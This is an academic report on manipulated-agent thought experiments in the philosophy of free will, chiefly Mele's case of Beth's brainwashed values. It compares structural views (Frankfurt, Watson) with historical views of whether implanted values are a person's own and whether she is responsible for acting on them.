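# Manipulated-agent thought experiments and the ownership of implanted values

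## Implanted values and three questions about them

In manipulated-agent thought experiments, someone secretly changes what a person cares about, and the person then acts on the change. Philosophers use them to test theories of free will, moral responsibility and autonomy (self-government). One of the most discussed is the story of Ann and Beth, which the philosopher Alfred Mele published in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*.

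Ann and Beth teach philosophy at the same college. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy. She has thought about her priorities for years and is confident that long days at the office would spoil a life she likes. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and they attribute it to her peculiar ranking of values. Without either woman's knowledge, he then hires brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking and erase any of her values that would compete with it.

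Beth is now what Mele calls Ann's "psychological twin" in her values. She stays late at the office and likes it. If she reflects on whether this is a good way to live, she concludes that it is, just as Ann does. But she remembers her old life, and the change surprises her. She thinks her old life must have gone stale without her noticing, and that she has finally come to appreciate philosophical work. In Mele's story, she never finds out that this explanation is wrong.

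Mele uses twins to test theories that make responsibility depend only on a person's present state of mind. The test is to look for two people who both meet a theory's conditions but have different histories. If only one of them is responsible, the theory is incomplete. Mele thinks there are such pairs, and he was still defending the relevance of history to responsibility in 2025. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, reaches the matching conclusion about autonomy, arguing that since nothing inside the two minds need differ, whatever separates Ann from Beth must lie in how they came to be as they are. Other philosophers reply that there is no important difference between them.

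### What it is to implant a value

This report uses "value" in Mele's thin sense, in which to value something is to have a positive motivation toward it and to believe that it is good. The sense is thin because the belief may be mistaken, so a person can value something worthless. An end is something a person values for its own sake and not only as a means. If Ann values her long hours because they produce good philosophy, and values philosophy for itself, then philosophy is an end of hers and the long hours are not. After the brainwashing, philosophy is an end of Beth's too.

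An implanted value is one that an outside intervention produced in a person without her consent or knowledge. The dean's method also involves what Mele calls bypassing, which means that the brainwashers gave Beth the value without engaging her capacities to assess, endorse and revise her values. Bypassing those capacities does not destroy them, and Beth can still reflect as well as she ever could.

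Implantation differs from more familiar ways of changing someone's behavior because it doesn't work through the person's capacity to weigh considerations. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, compares a charity worker who gives Valerie moral reasons to donate with a robber who offers her the choice of her money or her life. Both work through that capacity, although the robber does so only by presenting a consideration he expects to overwhelm her. By contrast, Todd suggests, neuroscientists who control a man through a chip in his brain manipulate him roughly as an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine.

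Everyday manipulation falls somewhere between. Guilt trips, flattery and nagging put pressure on a choice, but they usually leave the target some room to deliberate and leave most of her values unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the reprogramming of all or most of a mind, as described in the free will literature, "global manipulation", and observes that few people have explored how it relates to the everyday kind. Beth's case is closer to global manipulation, since the brainwashers rebuilt her whole order of priorities.

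Beth's brainwashing is harder to distinguish from ordinary upbringing. Parents shape a child's values long before she can consent to anything. But a small child has little capacity for assessing values, so there is little for her parents to bypass, and a decent upbringing leaves her able to question those values later. Beth already had that capacity and a settled view, and the dean overrode both. Still, Cyr, in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, cites Nomy Arpaly's remark that some people undergo changes in values as profound, uninvited and inexplicable to them as Beth's. Anyone who thinks the brainwashing disqualifies Beth's new values therefore needs to explain whether the same is true of values people acquire through conversion or becoming a parent.

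### Where the cases came from

Mele's story belongs to an older argument about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people can be free and morally responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. A compatibilist cannot excuse Beth merely because causes outside her control made her what she is, since under determinism the same is true of Ann. The compatibilist has to find some other difference between the two women or accept that Beth is responsible. Incompatibilists have built a general argument on this difficulty. Its best-known version is Derk Pereboom's story of Professor Plum, whom neuroscientists manipulate into committing murder.

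Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, traces the argument back to Richard Taylor, who in 1963 imagined a physiologist who can produce any volition in a man by pressing buttons on an instrument wired to him. The man does what he wills without obstruction, so he counts as free on the compatibilist theories Taylor was attacking, yet he looks like a puppet. Later compatibilists asked for more than an unobstructed will. Harry Frankfurt proposed that, roughly, a person acts freely when she is moved by a desire that she wants to be moved by. Michael Slote answered in 1980 with a man torn between two desires. A hypnotist secretly gives him a higher-order wish to act on one of them, and he does so without suspecting where his new decisiveness came from. Robert Kane called the general phenomenon "covert non-constraining control". The controller arranges what people will instead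 of forcing them to act against their wills, so they gladly do what he wants and feel no frustration. Kane thinks this shows what compatibilist freedom lacks, because in *Free Will* he defines free will as the power to be the "ultimate creator and sustainer of some of one's ...".

The secrecy has stayed in the cases ever since. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, notes that the intervention is typically supposed to be covert. This suits the purpose of the cases, because a victim who knew about the control might resist or resent it, and then she would no longer be the contented agent that the theories under test describe. But the standard stories therefore end before the victim learns of the intervention, and they leave open what she would think of her new values if she found out.

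### Responsibility, ownership and discovery

People who read about Beth often have a single reaction, that something is wrong, but that reaction can be about at least three different questions.

The responsibility question is whether Beth can fairly be praised or blamed for what she does from the new values. Cyr describes a variant in which Beth is a student whose professor has neuroscientists make her care more about her studies. She then drops a camping trip she had planned with friends, and they are offended. Many people, though not all, judge that she is not responsible for dropping the trip. The debate is about direct responsibility, which does not derive from responsibility for an earlier act. A drunk driver may be responsible for a crash because he was responsible for drinking, but the student did nothing earlier that could make her responsible in this way.

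The ownership question is whether the new values are Beth's own, which philosophers also call the question of whether they are authentic. It concerns the status of the values rather than the merit of any particular act, so it would arise even if Beth had not yet acted on them. Mele argues that the values are not her own because of how she acquired them and because she cannot now get rid of them.

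The discovery question is whether the values remain her ends once she learns that someone implanted them and how they did it. Suppose that a year later Beth finds the brainwashers' invoice in the dean's files. She can no longer believe the story she has been telling herself, that her life had gone stale and she had come to appreciate philosophy late. Does she still live for philosophy? One can read this as asking whether she would in fact keep living for it, or whether she would have reason to. The answers may well differ, since people do not always keep or give up commitments when they have good reason to.

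Deciding whether an agent is responsible for acting on implanted values does not settle whether those values are her own. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, report John Martin Fischer's argument that when a manipulated agent strikes us as not responsible, we are responding to her loss of autonomy, which responsibility does not require. If Fischer is right, Beth could be responsible for acting on values that are not her own. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. He discusses another of Mele's characters named Beth, whom manipulation turns into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because blame responds to the ill will a person shows toward others,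 and she shows ill will. He notes that an opponent could accept this but deny that the ill will is properly hers, a reply that makes sense only if showing ill will is different from owning it.

The same is true of the dean's Beth, in a milder way. Suppose that in March she cancels dinner with an old friend, with contempt for people who have time for dinner. The friend has been slighted whether or not the contempt is authentic. In December, after finding the invoice, Beth may renounce the new values or keep them, but neither decision settles whether she was to blame in March.

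Whether the value is Beth's own is also a separate question from whether it would survive her discovering where it came from. She might read the invoice, be furious with the dean, and go back to her manuscript because she still thinks it the most worthwhile thing she could be doing. A philosopher who thinks that origins matter could say that the value was foreign to her all year, and might say that it still is, while admitting that philosophy is plainly her end. Or she might read the invoice and find that she no longer cares about the work. A philosopher who ties ownership to present psychology alone would then have to say that the value was fully hers until that afternoon, and that she lost it on learning a fact about its past.

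A desire's respectable origin does not guarantee that a person governs herself in keeping it, either. Weimer retells Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study addiction from within. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she cannot get rid of the craving. Alice chose the desire and has always known where it came from. Mele still denies that she governs herself in continuing to have it, because she rationally judges it best to be rid of it but cannot lose it. She turned against the desire because of a fact about where it was leading, and the invoice contains no such fact about philosophy.

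### Why discovery is a special kind of information

The discovery question has had the least attention of the three. The closest proposal in the literature is John Christman's, that a value is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it arose. But Christman uses this hypothetical reaction as a test of ownership. What the person actually aims at after she finds out how she got the value is a separate question, and it matters to anyone who wants to respect informed preferences.

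An informed preference is what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. The idea is attractive because people often want something only because they are mistaken, and giving it to them does not help them. Usually the mistake is about means. Todd discusses an example of Joel Rudinow's in which a man at a fork in the road sends travelers who ask for Pinsk to Minsk instead. If the travelers learn the truth, they will turn round. Their destination is still Pinsk, so we can easily identify their informed preference by holding the destination fixed and correcting the route.

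Many facts about Beth's new life work the same way. If she learned that twelve-hour days were making her arguments worse, she would cut her hours for the sake of the philosophy. The invoice concerns why she values philosophy at all, not whether her methods are poor or philosophy is dull, so there may be nothing to hold fixed while she corrects the rest. In Mele's sense, one of the two parts of valuing something is believing that it is good. Beth may well hold that belief less firmly after learning that contractors installed it to suit her employer, or she may find it unchanged.

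It is also unclear which standpoint Beth should judge from. Weimer points out that a manipulator need not damage his victim's ability to reflect. He can make the implanted values so central that she generally starts from them when she evaluates herself, and measures the more peripheral parts of her life against them. If Beth asks whether a life of philosophy is worth keeping, her answer will depend largely on the values that the dean paid for. She would answer differently if she judged by her earlier values, but the brainwashers eradicated the ones that competed, and she now only remembers having held them. More ordinary information will not settle which answer should count as her informed view. A friend who has to decide something on Beth's behalf could know every fact in the case and still not know which life to help her toward.

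## The structural view: a value is one's own if one stands behind it now

The simplest way to choose between Beth's two standpoints is to take her current one. On the structural view, also called internalism, whether a value is a person's own depends only on her present psychology, and chiefly on whether she stands behind the value. Beth stands behind her devotion to philosophy, so it is hers, whatever the dean did to produce it. Harry Frankfurt, the view's best-known defender, kept revising it from 1971 into the 2000s, partly in answer to objections about people like Beth.

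### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt begins with first-order desires, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette. People also have desires about their desires. The smoker, for example, may wish that she didn't want to smoke. When someone wants a particular first-order desire to move her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. In *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, Matheson (2018) explains that, on Frankfurt's account, a person's will has the right structure when the desire that actually moves her is the one she wants to move her. She then identifies with that desire.

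Frankfurt illustrated this with two drug addicts whose cravings are so strong that they will take the drug whatever they think about it. One does not want to act on his craving, so he takes the drug against his will. The other is glad to act on his. Talbert explains that the willing addict is no freer to resist than the unwilling one, but he has made his will his own by endorsing the desire he acts on. The example does not depend on how either man became addicted.

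A second-order volition is only a desire, so it is unclear why it should settle what a person really wants. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, asks why the person would not need a third-order desire to back it, and a fourth-order desire to back that. Frankfurt answered that people can end the series by committing themselves decisively. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as deciding that no further checking is warranted, much as someone stops rechecking a sum. On Frankfurt's account, the person also expects that accurate future reviews would confirm her decision. The notes question this last part, since someone could surely identify with a belief without being confident that she will never reopen the matter.

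Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted when no conflict remains among her higher-order attitudes. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will*, quotes Frankfurt's description of a man in the opposite condition. His second-order desires conflict so badly that he cannot side with any of his first-order desires, and he becomes a "helpless bystander to the forces that move him".

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, describes identification as the default condition. People mostly accept what they find in themselves without noticing, and even weary resignation counts as identification. The exceptions are desires that a person pushes away, or "externalizes". Such a desire may still overpower her, but it gives her no reason to act. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden desire to kill a son he loves, which fills him with revulsion. He denies that he would have even a weak reason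 to shoot his son.

In 1975 Don Locke objected to Frankfurt that a devil or neurologist could manipulate someone into meeting all the conditions. Frankfurt replied that the causes of a person's identifications are "irrelevant" to whether he acts freely and responsibly. In 2002, answering the same challenge from John Martin Fischer, he added that the person's desires and attitudes must be "relatively well integrated into his general psychic condition", because otherwise they are intruders and not genuinely his. A stray feeling that a manipulator inserts may therefore not be the victim's own, though a whole "new character" can be. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, reports Frankfurt's reasoning that circumstances beyond our control shape everyone, so a person should be judged by what he is now and not by "the history of our development".

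### Watson's version

Gary Watson defended a different structural account in the 1975 article "Free Agency". He objected that bringing second-order desires into a conflict only adds more desires to it. He looked instead to a person's evaluative judgments about what is worth doing or having. Talbert quotes Watson's example of a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She does not value the child's being drowned, because she sees nothing good in it. Frankfurt would also say that the urge is not what she really wants, but he would explain this by saying that she recoils from the urge.

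Frankfurt's test mostly concerns the motivational part of valuing in Mele's thin sense, and Watson's mostly concerns the belief. Beth passes both tests because she embraces her new zest for work and, on reflection, judges that the life it leads to is good. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) therefore names both Frankfurt and Watson as internalists, the camp he argues against.

### The case for ignoring history

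Frankfurt holds that a person becomes responsible for her character by taking responsibility for it now, whether or not she produced it. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because their own choices helped to form them.

One reason to side with Frankfurt is that nobody chooses the values she starts with. Mele describes a killer named Chuck who, when he was younger, sometimes felt guilty about torturing animals and deliberately trained himself not to. If anyone made his own character, Chuck did. But Talbert points out that only someone who already found such a life attractive would have done this, and Chuck did not choose to find it attractive. Watson similarly argued that even if Robert Alton Harris, a real murderer, had deliberately launched himself on a career of crime, that choice would have come from a self "already morally marred". One can always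 ask where the earlier values came from, and Talbert thinks that a believer in historical conditions has no principled place to stop asking.

Most people do far less to shape themselves than Chuck did. McKenna imagines Ann*, a version of Ann whose parents were obsessive professors. She absorbed their devotion to work without ever seriously considering it. If Beth's passivity is enough to make her values foreign to her, it is hard to see why Ann*'s passivity would not make her values foreign too.

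Ann* had years to absorb her values, whereas Beth changed abruptly. But people also change abruptly without being brainwashed. A man who has never cared for children holds his newborn daughter and finds that she now matters more to him than his career. He did not plan this and could not have argued himself into it beforehand, yet nobody tells him that his love for her is not really his. Matheson thinks that Paul was responsible for what he did after his conversion on the road to Damascus, even though his character had changed so suddenly.

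These cases show that a radical, unplanned change is not enough to make the resulting values foreign. They show less about bypassing, because the father is responding to his daughter and Paul was responding to what he took to be God, whereas Beth's change was not a response to anything in philosophy. A defender of the structural view can reply that neither man weighed his new values before he had them, and that Beth, like them, can assess hers now.

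Talbert also argues from the position of people Beth might harm. Suppose her implanted zeal leads her to injure Ann deliberately, to hold back Ann's research. If Ann may not blame Beth, she has to regard the injury as she would an accident or a mauling by a wild animal, even though a cool and reflective colleague injured her out of contempt. He finds it implausible, too, that Beth could go ten years after the brainwashing without doing anything that deserves praise or blame. Yet if she is not responsible at first, it is hard to say what would make her responsible later. She could step back and assess her values, but the brainwashing would affect that assessment as much as it affected her first acceptance of them. Talbert concludes that she does not need to do anything to make the values more fully her own.

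This argument strongly supports a conclusion about blame, but it gives less support to one about ownership. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes two reasons for asking whether an attitude belongs to someone. People may want to know whether she deserves credit or criticism for it, or what makes it fully her own, in the sense of being part of who she is. The second question is rooted more in her own concerns. Beth's contempt belongs to her for the purpose of criticism, and Talbert himself claims only that her values are hers in the way that matters for responsibility.

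### Suzie Instant

McKenna offers the structural view another kind of support. He imagines that a god creates a thirty-year-old woman, Suzie Instant, all at once in a deterministic world. She is psychologically healthy and has a full set of false memories, and she believes she formed her values through years of effort. The same god also makes a fertilized egg and leaves it to develop normally. Thirty years later it has become Suzie Normal, whose present state of mind exactly matches Suzie Instant's.

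Both women then face the same choice, such as whether to spend a weekend working on an article or attend a beloved sister's wedding. Both choose the article, and both could have chosen the wedding in whatever sense compatibilists think matters. A compatibilist will find it hard to deny that Suzie Normal acts freely. McKenna suggests that it would then be arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant acts freely merely because her psychology was produced in a moment and Suzie Normal's over thirty years. If Suzie Instant is responsible because of her present psychology alone, then Beth, who can have the same psychology, is responsible too.

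Someone who thinks history matters can answer that Beth was brainwashed, whereas Suzie Instant has no history at all, and perhaps responsibility requires only the absence of a bad history. McKenna asks what would make a history bad in the relevant way. If brainwashers replaced Ann*'s values, they would not be destroying anything she had worked for. His best explanation of why this would still undermine her freedom is that they would take away her opportunity to shape her own values. But Suzie Instant never had that opportunity either, so the explanation counts against her freedom as well.

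These intuitions conflict, since Suzie Instant seems responsible and Beth seems not to be. McKenna did not choose between them in 2012, and he called Beth's case a powerful one for the historical side. Matheson lists him among the historicists, based on an article McKenna published in 2016. The comparison therefore shows that the historical view also has an awkward case to explain, but it is far from showing that the structural view is right.

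### Implanting the endorsement

The main objection to Frankfurt is that whoever implants a value can implant the endorsement of it too. Beth's approval of her new life does little to show that her new values are her own if the dean had that approval implanted as well. In a smaller-scale example from Matheson, a stage hypnotist named Garibaldi secretly gives Larry a desire to rob a bank, along with a second-order volition to act on that desire. Larry robs the bank the next day. He endorses his desire to do it, but Matheson agrees with Frankfurt's critics that the desire is not Larry's own.

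Frankfurt can say that Larry does not own his desire, because it is poorly integrated with the rest of his mind. He cannot say this about Beth, whose whole order of priorities now supports her work, and he accepts that someone in her position is responsible. McKenna suggests several ways to make this easier to believe. Ann may be responsible for more than Beth is, since she is also responsible for having become so devoted to work. People may also mistakenly think that holding Beth responsible would mean overlooking the wrong the dean did to her. And there can be good reasons to go easy on a blameworthy person, such as a child who lies because bullies torment him. McKenna asks readers to imagine Beth cunningly cheating them out of money and to consider whether resentment would be out of place.

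All of these suggestions concern blame. Someone who judges that Beth's love of philosophy is not her own may not be thinking about blame, so the suggestions do little to explain that judgment away.

David Shoemaker, whose reply Weimer reports, is less willing to accept the verdict. He proposes that implanted attitudes are not a person's own because she cannot critically reflect on them and change them. This would explain why values aren't a victim's own if her brainwashers made her unable to question them. But Weimer objects that Beth can still reflect, even if she usually starts from the new values. If Shoemaker required a greater ability to question one's deepest values than Beth has, he might have to say that many people whom nobody has manipulated, including Ann, don't have values of their own either.

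Matheson proposes that a person owns an attitude only if it belongs to, or partly rests on, a coherent set of psychological states. On his account, coherence requires that an ideal narrator who knows everything in the person's mind could tell an intelligible story about why she acted, drawing on her memories, her plans and her beliefs about how she became the sort of person who does such things. It does not require consistency, since a man who is torn about giving to charity can own both of his inclinations. But the narrator could not tell such a story about Larry, because apart from the implanted desires nothing in his mind points toward robbing banks.

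Matheson tests this on Mele's other Beth, the sweet woman who wakes up with a killer's values but keeps her own memories. In Mele's telling she is merely surprised. Matheson thinks she would be horrified, and might correctly suspect that someone else was responsible for the change. Her new values make no sense in light of her memories, so she does not own them. If the manipulators also gave her matching false memories, the values would make sense and she would own them. But then, Matheson argues, she would no longer be the same person, at least in the sense that matters for responsibility.

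This position has the odd consequence that a manipulator can make a foreign value the victim's own by manipulating the victim more thoroughly. This is less odd when hardly anything is left of the original person, because we can then say that the victim has become someone else. That reply helps less with the dean's Beth, who keeps her memories, her job and presumably much of her personality. She also believes that she changed because her old life had gone stale. This belief is false, but Matheson allows false memories to contribute to coherence and even suggests that a single false memory of a religious conversion might be enough. By his standard Beth probably owns her new values, just as she does by Frankfurt's.

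### What the view implies about discovery

Suppose Beth finds the invoice. If she remains wholehearted about philosophy, the value is still hers. On Frankfurt's account, she only has to continue accepting it, even wearily, and doesn't have to reaffirm it.

The discovery may instead divide her, so that she wants her love of philosophy to go on guiding her but also wants no part of a love that the dean had implanted in her. While she can't decide between the two, the value is no longer fully hers, and the wish to be free of it isn't fully hers either. She would then be close to Frankfurt's helpless bystander, working late but unable to say whether she wants the desire that keeps her there.

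If Beth renounces the value, it becomes an outside force, even if it still makes her go to the office on Sundays. Frankfurt holds that people who renounce a trait and struggle conscientiously against it are no longer responsible for its persistence, though they are still responsible for bringing it about if they did so. Beth did not bring about her value, so if she struggled against it in this way, she would be responsible for neither its origin nor its persistence. Her contempt for her friend in March would still have been her own, because she stood behind it then.

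As MIT OpenCourseWare's notes present the account, Frankfurt's remark about future reviews is consistent with this last point, because identification requires only that Beth expect accurate reflection to confirm her commitment. She would have expected this in March, even though reflection did not confirm the commitment in December. If the expectation also had to be true, ownership would depend on how she would respond to facts she did not yet know, and the account would come close to Christman's test.

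Structural theorists can also disagree about how to treat a reaction. Suppose Beth stops believing that philosophy is especially worthwhile, but she still loves doing it and is glad that she does. Frankfurt could say that the value remains hers, while on Watson's account she has lost the judgment that made it hers. Or suppose she disapproves of her ambition but still finds another publication enticing. Watson thought that people who give in to desires they officially oppose are usually "not so much overpowered by brute force as seduced", and Talbert argues that such a person may still be blameworthy. By Matheson's standard, mixed feelings alone would not stop the value from being hers. The discovery would matter more because she could no longer believe her story about a life gone stale. Whether the narrator could still make sense of her would depend on what she came to believe and plan instead.

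On all of these accounts, the news affects ownership only through its effect on Beth, and this has two surprising consequences. Suppose a clerk has typed Ann's name on the invoice by mistake and Ann reads it first. If she believes the invoice and cannot decide whether to go on caring about philosophy, her value stops being fully her own, although nobody implanted it. Beth has not heard the news, so she still owns her implanted value.

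The brainwashers could also have prepared for the discovery by making Beth indifferent to where her values came from. She would then read the invoice and go back to work. If her indifference fitted in well enough with the rest of her mind, Frankfurt would have to count it as her own, and the value would remain hers.

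## The historical view: Mele's account of values acquired without control

On the structural view, a clerk's typing error can make Ann lose ownership of a value that nobody implanted, while Beth still owns one that the dean paid to have implanted. Anyone who thinks these verdicts should be reversed will want ownership to depend on how the two women actually acquired their values. That is the historical view, also called externalism, and Alfred Mele has defended versions of it for thirty years. His 1995 book gives an account of when a value is not a person's own. His 2019 book, *Manipulated Agents*, gives a principle about when a person is not responsible for acting on her values, and he restated that principle in 2025. The account and the principle are easy to confuse because he supports both with stories about manipulation.

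### Chuck and Sally

The stories in Mele's later work are harsher than Beth's. One is about Chuck, the man who trained himself to stop feeling guilty about torturing animals. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes a version in which he did this freely and trained himself to bully vulnerable people just as wholeheartedly. He now enjoys killing, and today he stalked and killed a homeless man named Don.

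Sally, in Mele's story One Bad Day, also made her own character. As a teenager she came to see herself as self-centered, petty and somewhat cruel, and she worked hard to change. By the start of the story she is exceptionally kind, and her values leave no room for even a desire to do anyone serious harm. While she sleeps, psychologists who have worked out Chuck's system of values erase her competing values and implant his, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbor George, which surprises her, although she has never liked him. When she thinks it over, she finds that the desire fits her values and that she has no good reason to hold back as long as she can get away with it. She kills him that afternoon. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* reproduces a fuller text, in which the manipulators undo all their work when she falls asleep that night.

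Mele judges that Chuck is responsible for killing Don but Sally is not responsible for killing George. He builds the story so that Sally meets Frankfurt's conditions. She has no reservations about her desire, and it fits well with the rest of her new values. If Mele is right about Sally, those conditions are not enough for responsibility.

In *Manipulated Agents*, Wenzel also describes a converse story, One Good Day, in which manipulators make Chuck kind and he does a good deed that Sally would also do. Mele thinks Chuck deserves no praise for it, so Mele isn't just being lenient toward manipulated people. But his readers may still be following their feelings about the two characters, since someone who likes Sally and loathes Chuck would also want to excuse her and deny him credit.

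Mele explains the verdict on Sally by citing several facts that jointly excuse her. Killing George was not an option for her before the manipulation, and she was largely responsible for being that sort of person. He adds the facts about her new values and abilities, and the facts that account for the killing. This is closer to a list of what matters than to an explanation of why it matters, and it leaves some questions open, such as how to judge a Sally who was born kind and never had to work at it.

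### When a value is not one's own

Mele's 1995 account describes one way a value can fail to belong to the person who has it. As Weimer sets it out, the person is "compelled" to have the value, in a special sense that Mele marks with an asterisk. This means that she acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it.

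A value is practically unsheddable for someone during a period if she cannot bring about the conditions that would enable her to lose it, and those conditions will not arise on their own. Mele's example is a devoted father who cannot rid himself of his love for his children. He would have a decisive reason to try if CIA agents convinced him that they would destroy the children's lives unless he stopped caring about them, and would look after them if he did. But no agents are coming and he can't summon them, so for now his love is practically unsheddable.

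Nobody would conclude that the father's love isn't his own. The same goes for the convictions of Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could do no other when he refused to recant. On Mele's account, an unsheddable value is foreign only if the person also acquired it through bypassing. Weimer explains that, on this view, a value is in no sense someone's own if she had no part in bringing it about and cannot now get rid of it. The father and Luther presumably had some part in forming their values.

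Mele adds two exceptions. Bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it herself, for example by paying a hypnotist to make her enjoy exercise. It also doesn't count if she has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the new value, unless those attitudes are themselves unsheddable and result from bypassing she didn't arrange. Without this last condition, a manipulator could make an implanted value the victim's own by implanting a few more that supported it.

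The first exception may not fully hold. In *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Matheson (2023) argues that people who freely and knowingly manipulate themselves do not always remain fully responsible for what they do afterward, though they are more responsible than people manipulated by someone else. His argument is about responsibility, but if arranging the change sometimes preserves responsibility only in part, it may not fully preserve ownership either.

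On the morning of her bad day, Sally has values that are clearly not her own. She took no part in acquiring them, did not arrange for anyone else to implant them, and could not get rid of them before the afternoon. She already disliked her neighbor George, but that dislike does not support a killer's outlook on life.

Beth was a philosopher before the dean intervened, and presumably she already valued philosophy, though she valued many other things more. That moderate interest was hers and may still be. The brainwashers made her value philosophy above everything else. Her earlier attitudes did not support that ranking, because she had thought about such a life for years and decided against it. So the ranking is the foreign value, and if she ever tries to go back, she could give it up without giving up philosophy.

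Mele's account deliberately gives only one way in which a value can fail to be a person's own, and leaves room for others. Weimer thinks Mele needs at least one more condition for self-government because of the case of Alice, the addiction specialist who deliberately made herself a heroin addict. Nothing bypassed her capacities, so she is not compelled in Mele's sense, yet Mele himself denies that she governs herself in keeping her craving.

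### Acting on an implanted value

Bypassing alone does not excuse an agent, as Mele illustrates with the case of Carl, who has promised himself to give up snacks for six months. Every day Carl feels a few moderately strong urges to snack. He can always resist them, but sometimes he gives in. Suppose a manipulator uses subliminal messages to produce one such urge a day, and Carl gives in to about 5 percent of these. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge was natural or induced. In both cases he could have resisted, and he had his own resolution to help him.

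If bypassing were enough to excuse someone, it would also excuse a great many other people. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, notes that many everyday influences probably affect people's attitudes in this way. A philosopher who wants to excuse Sally without excusing nearly everybody therefore has to say what else was wrong in her case.

Mele's 2019 principle is an attempt to do so. It says that a person does not act freely, and is not responsible for what she does, if four conditions all hold. As Mele restates them in 2025, they are roughly these:

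1. For years, until the manipulators intervened, the person's values ruled out her even acquiring a desire to do that type of thing. Sally's kindness ruled out any desire to kill.
2. She was morally responsible for having those long-standing values. Sally was, because she had worked to become kind.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracted her. The psychologists did this to Sally overnight.
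4. The change left her in one of two positions. Perhaps she can refrain, but only because of values that the manipulation produced and that are radically unlike the ones it erased. If Sally can hold back that afternoon, it will be out of something like Chuck's caution, since her kindness has gone. Or perhaps her new values leave her unable to refrain in the way that Luther was unable to recant.

The reference to Luther comes from Daniel Dennett. As De Marco explains, a person with this kind of inability cannot act differently because he sees so clearly what the situation calls for, and his powers of rational control are in good order. Luther's inability was thus unlike paralysis or an irresistible craving. Sally may see just as clearly that George should die.

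The 1995 account is about having a value and the 2019 principle is about acting on one, and De Marco points out that the two can give different results. Suppose the psychologists overlook Sally's old devotion to her father, who would be heartbroken if she went to prison. She still acquired her ruthless values through bypassing and still cannot shed them, so they are still not her own. But now she could refrain from killing George for her father's sake, and the psychologists did not implant her love for her father. The fourth condition therefore fails, and the principle no longer excuses her. Because the principle covers only when people are not responsible, it doesn't show that she is responsible, but it leaves open that she is responsible for acting on a value that isn't her own.

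The principle also does little to show that Beth, in the example with the dean, is not responsible for what she does. In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr imagines her staying late at the office to review a manuscript, which she would not have done before the brainwashing. Her old values made this unlikely but hardly ruled out her ever wanting to do it. The first condition is therefore not met, and someone who thinks Beth is not responsible for her late evenings needs a different reason. The 1995 account doesn't have this limitation, because on that account her new ranking of values can fail to be her own even if each evening's work is the sort of thing she might once have done.

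This may be partly because the principle no longer uses the notion central to the account of ownership. Cyr observes that Mele dropped "unsheddable values" from his conditions on responsibility in 2019, after exchanges with Michael McKenna in which the two had misunderstood each other's terms. The change makes sense for a principle about action, since most people who couldn't stop valuing their health this afternoon could still skip their exercise.

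### Whether a person needs a past

Mele's requirement is negative, in that it requires only that a responsible person not have a certain kind of history. A positive requirement would say that she must have a certain kind of history, so nobody could be responsible for the first thing she did. Historicists disagree about which requirement is right, and the answer affects what they can say about Suzie Instant, whom a god creates as a thirty-year-old woman.

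Mele's own example is Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of them at once. In 1995 he argued that, other things being equal, nothing prevents her from having her values autonomously from the first moment. If so, she could also be responsible for acting on them before she has any past. Mele does not claim that Athena is possible. If Donald Davidson is right that thoughts depend on a history of contact with the world, she would have no thoughts yet and so could not act.

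He therefore invented a second kind of being that avoids Davidson's worry. Technicians grow cloned human bodies and keep them unconscious for years while exercising their muscles. They then give each body a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories. The resulting "minuteling" can live for no more than a minute. Mele imagines a minuteling and an ordinary adult with the same psychology facing the same moral decision. He asks whether the minuteling is responsible for its decision, but has no answer. It is hard even to say whether this is the minuteling's first action, because if it is the same person as the original, its first action happened long ago.

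Mele suggests that stories about instant agents are hard to judge because they combine a first action with adult behavior that may be as serious as murder, and people have no practice in judging that combination. The first action for which a real child is responsible will be something small, such as helping a playmate find his shoes.

Mele can leave these questions open because his requirement is negative. A historicist who follows him can say that Suzie Instant is responsible and Sally isn't, since only Sally has the wrong kind of past. This answers the objection that historicists must treat the two alike, but it does not by itself explain why Sally's past is the wrong kind.

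John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defended a much stronger, positive requirement in 1998. They apply the word "ownership" to the mechanism behind an action, such as a person's ordinary way of deliberating, rather than to values. A person must own this mechanism, and she comes to own it by "taking responsibility" for it. To do this, she must see herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world and as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. She must also base these beliefs in an appropriate way on her evidence, which ordinarily means that she learned them partly from the results of her actions. An instant agent could have these beliefs but could not have acquired them in this way.

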